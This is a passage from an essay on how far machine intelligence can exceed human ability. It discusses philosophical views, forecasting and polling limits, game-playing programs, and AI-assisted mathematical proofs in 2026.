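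Deutsch's remedy is to add hardware to people. But Chalmers counts a brain with artificial parts as an artificial system, so a person who kept up with the machines this way would be AI+ in his terms. Hutter expects the artificial part of such a hybrid to grow until the biological brain is unnecessary. Their disagreement with Deutsch is therefore partly about what counts as human. Deutsch doesn't deny that intelligence could go far beyond that of the brains we have now.

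### Goals and tools

Hutter considers another way we might be close to the ceiling. Behaviour that seems irrational often makes sense once people identify the right goal. For example, turning down a small share of a prize seems foolish if the goal is money, but sensible if the goal is a reputation for refusing unfair offers. We may already be "near-optimal goal achievers", he writes, in which case machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so. He doubts this but can't rule it out.

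We can make almost anyone look optimal by choosing the goal after seeing what they do. A chess player who loses every game, for example, is nearly perfect if the goal is to lose. If we fix the goal in advance, such as winning at chess or curing a disease, people clearly fall short much of the time.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) question whether individual intelligence is the right thing to compare. They distinguish it from *techne*, a more general ability to solve problems, including with the help of technology. Human techne has improved considerably over historical time, though human intelligence has changed little. An engineer today can design a suspension bridge that an equally clever ancient Egyptian could not, because the Egyptian had no steel, calculus or computers.

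They also note that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so if machine techne overtook ours, it would probably overtake different people at different times, and the transition would be prolonged rather than explosive. They conclude that human organisations could control AI. This argument concerns pace, but the history of techne also bears on the ceiling. It suggests that minds could do much more than ours can now, and that people have already become much more capable without becoming more intelligent.

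It also means that a fair test should compare machines with people who have tools and colleagues. Much of AI's progress came from absorbing human techne. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that billions of documents gave AI systems the results of thousands of years of people's observations and experiments. The paper predicts diminishing returns from further training on this knowledge, since the systems have already absorbed most of it. To get far beyond us, machines would have to discover new knowledge themselves.

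### Tasks that leave little room

On some tasks, people already perform close to the practical ceiling. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die more than one time in six, however intelligent they are. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that many practical tasks involve irreducible uncertainty, so even very capable AI may not do much better than human experts. For example, no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has reliable data on what people feel from moment to moment.

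More data doesn't always help. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, discusses problems that remain however large the sample is. Recent American election polls commonly get answers from less than 2% of the people they contact. Suppose 2% answer, and 60% of those support candidate A. If none of the people who didn't answer support A, A's true support is 1.2%, and if all of them do, it is 99.2%. Making ten times as many calls with the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range.

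A pollster can narrow it only with a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who didn't answer, and stronger assumptions are less credible. Medical trials have a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who received one treatment would have done on another. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI methods will outperform humans here. They are right that intelligence can't replace the missing answers, but a more intelligent machine might still find a new source of data, such as records nobody had thought to use.

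Chaotic systems, in which small errors grow rapidly, impose another limit. Suppose a weather forecaster measures temperature to within 0.1 °C, the error doubles every two days, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 °C. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. More precise measurements help surprisingly little:

| Error at the start | Doublings until the forecast is useless | Useful forecast |
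|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 5 | 10 days |
| 0.0001 °C | about 15 | 30 days |
| 0.0000001 °C | about 25 | 50 days |

Every thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only ten doublings of the error, or twenty days, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. In the real atmosphere the extension would be shorter, since errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster. A perfect reasoner with today's thermometers could forecast no further ahead than the first row shows. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that such limits apply to systems of any size, and that a system with finite precision can't, in general, work out how far ahead it can predict.

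The limit on forecasting restricts what a machine could achieve less strictly than what it could predict, because a machine that can act can correct errors as they arise. A cyclist can't forecast every wobble of the next mile but stays upright by correcting each one as it comes.

Pinker told Walker that a runaway AI seems remote, partly because of the need for slow experiments. Deutsch agreed, and added that a machine would need experiments to improve its own hardware. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an early list of objections with replies, answers a similar point from Jeff Hawkins with a scenario in which billions of sub-agents learn all over the world and share the results. This helps only when the lessons are independent, because two ten-year trials still take twenty years if one depends on the result of the other.

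### Checkers, chess and Go

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved checkers, after running computers on the problem on and off since 1989. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program Chinook can no longer lose, so no person or machine can be better than it at avoiding defeat.

The best human checkers player was already very close to that ceiling. Marion Tinsley, the dominant player of the twentieth century, lost fewer than ten games in over forty years of serious play. In 1994 he drew all six games he played in a match against an earlier version of Chinook before illness forced him to withdraw. Checkers has far too many positions for a person to search, so the best humans can be close to the ceiling even on an enormously complicated task.

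In chess, by contrast, the best program is far stronger than the best human. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, had a rating of about 2,840, while the program Stockfish had about 3,650 on a list for computers. The 800-point gap is only approximate because the two lists rate different groups of players. Ord explains that these ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so Stockfish is about a hundred times as strong as Carlsen. Even though people have studied chess for centuries, Carlsen could expect to score only about one point in a hundred games against it.

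It is harder to say how far Stockfish is from perfect play. From the normal starting position, the best programs draw nearly all their games with each other, so organisers start their games from unbalanced positions to get more decisive results. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player might rarely beat Stockfish from the normal start. Exact answers exist only for positions with a few pieces left, including all those with seven or fewer, counting the kings. In some of these, the winning side needs more than 500 perfect moves to force checkmate, and no grandmaster could find them all.

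In Go, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 100 games to none. DeepMind gave the two programs Elo ratings of 3,739 and 5,185. Handicap games measure the distance from humans more directly. In 2018 Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, lost to the program Fine Art even though he started with a two-stone advantage.

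Yet programs far better than humans can still be well short of perfect. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program, using a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. A perfect player would have no such weakness. The program's results against ordinary opponents had not shown how far it was from perfect play.

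Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner can lose a game if the other side has a large enough advantage. A perfect chess player who started without a queen would almost certainly lose to a grandmaster with plenty of time to think.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is much more open-ended than games, which have fixed rules and a small set of possible moves. AI has recently proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that people had failed to prove for generations. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification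 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

It was one of several such results that year. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also list a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

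These results are better evidence than chess that unaided human intelligence is below the ceiling. Many of the best mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and for 167 years none succeeded. The proof doesn't show what a machine can do alone, because Alpöge guided the approach. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

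Deutsch could accept all this and still say that the machine's advantage is speed and memory. At one line a minute, a person would need about 140 working years to read 17 million lines. Reading the shorter version, which has 76,000 lines, would take less than eight months. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) checked that version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The length of a proof doesn't show that it contains an idea no human could grasp. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a stricter test for general intelligence, in which an AI would have to solve quantum gravity and explain why it chose that problem and how it found the solution. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch would find that convincing. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't test whether an AI can choose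 its own problem, because people chose it long before any computer existed.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machines, because a computer can check every step of a proof and the work doesn't depend on clinical trials or surveys with missing answers. An equally large advance in medicine or politics would have to overcome limits on data and prediction as well, so machines may have much less room to surpass humans there.

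There is no hardest theorem. Logicians have shown that no computable formula can put an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, given the length of its statement. Any machine with finite memory will therefore face theorems that it can easily state but whose proofs it has no room to write down. Only physical and practical constraints can limit how much mathematics a machine can prove, and the proofs of 2026 don't show how close the machines are to those limits. P versus NP was still open in late November. If machines work on it for another ten years without success, the proof may be beyond any machine that people can build, or the machines may need only one more idea.
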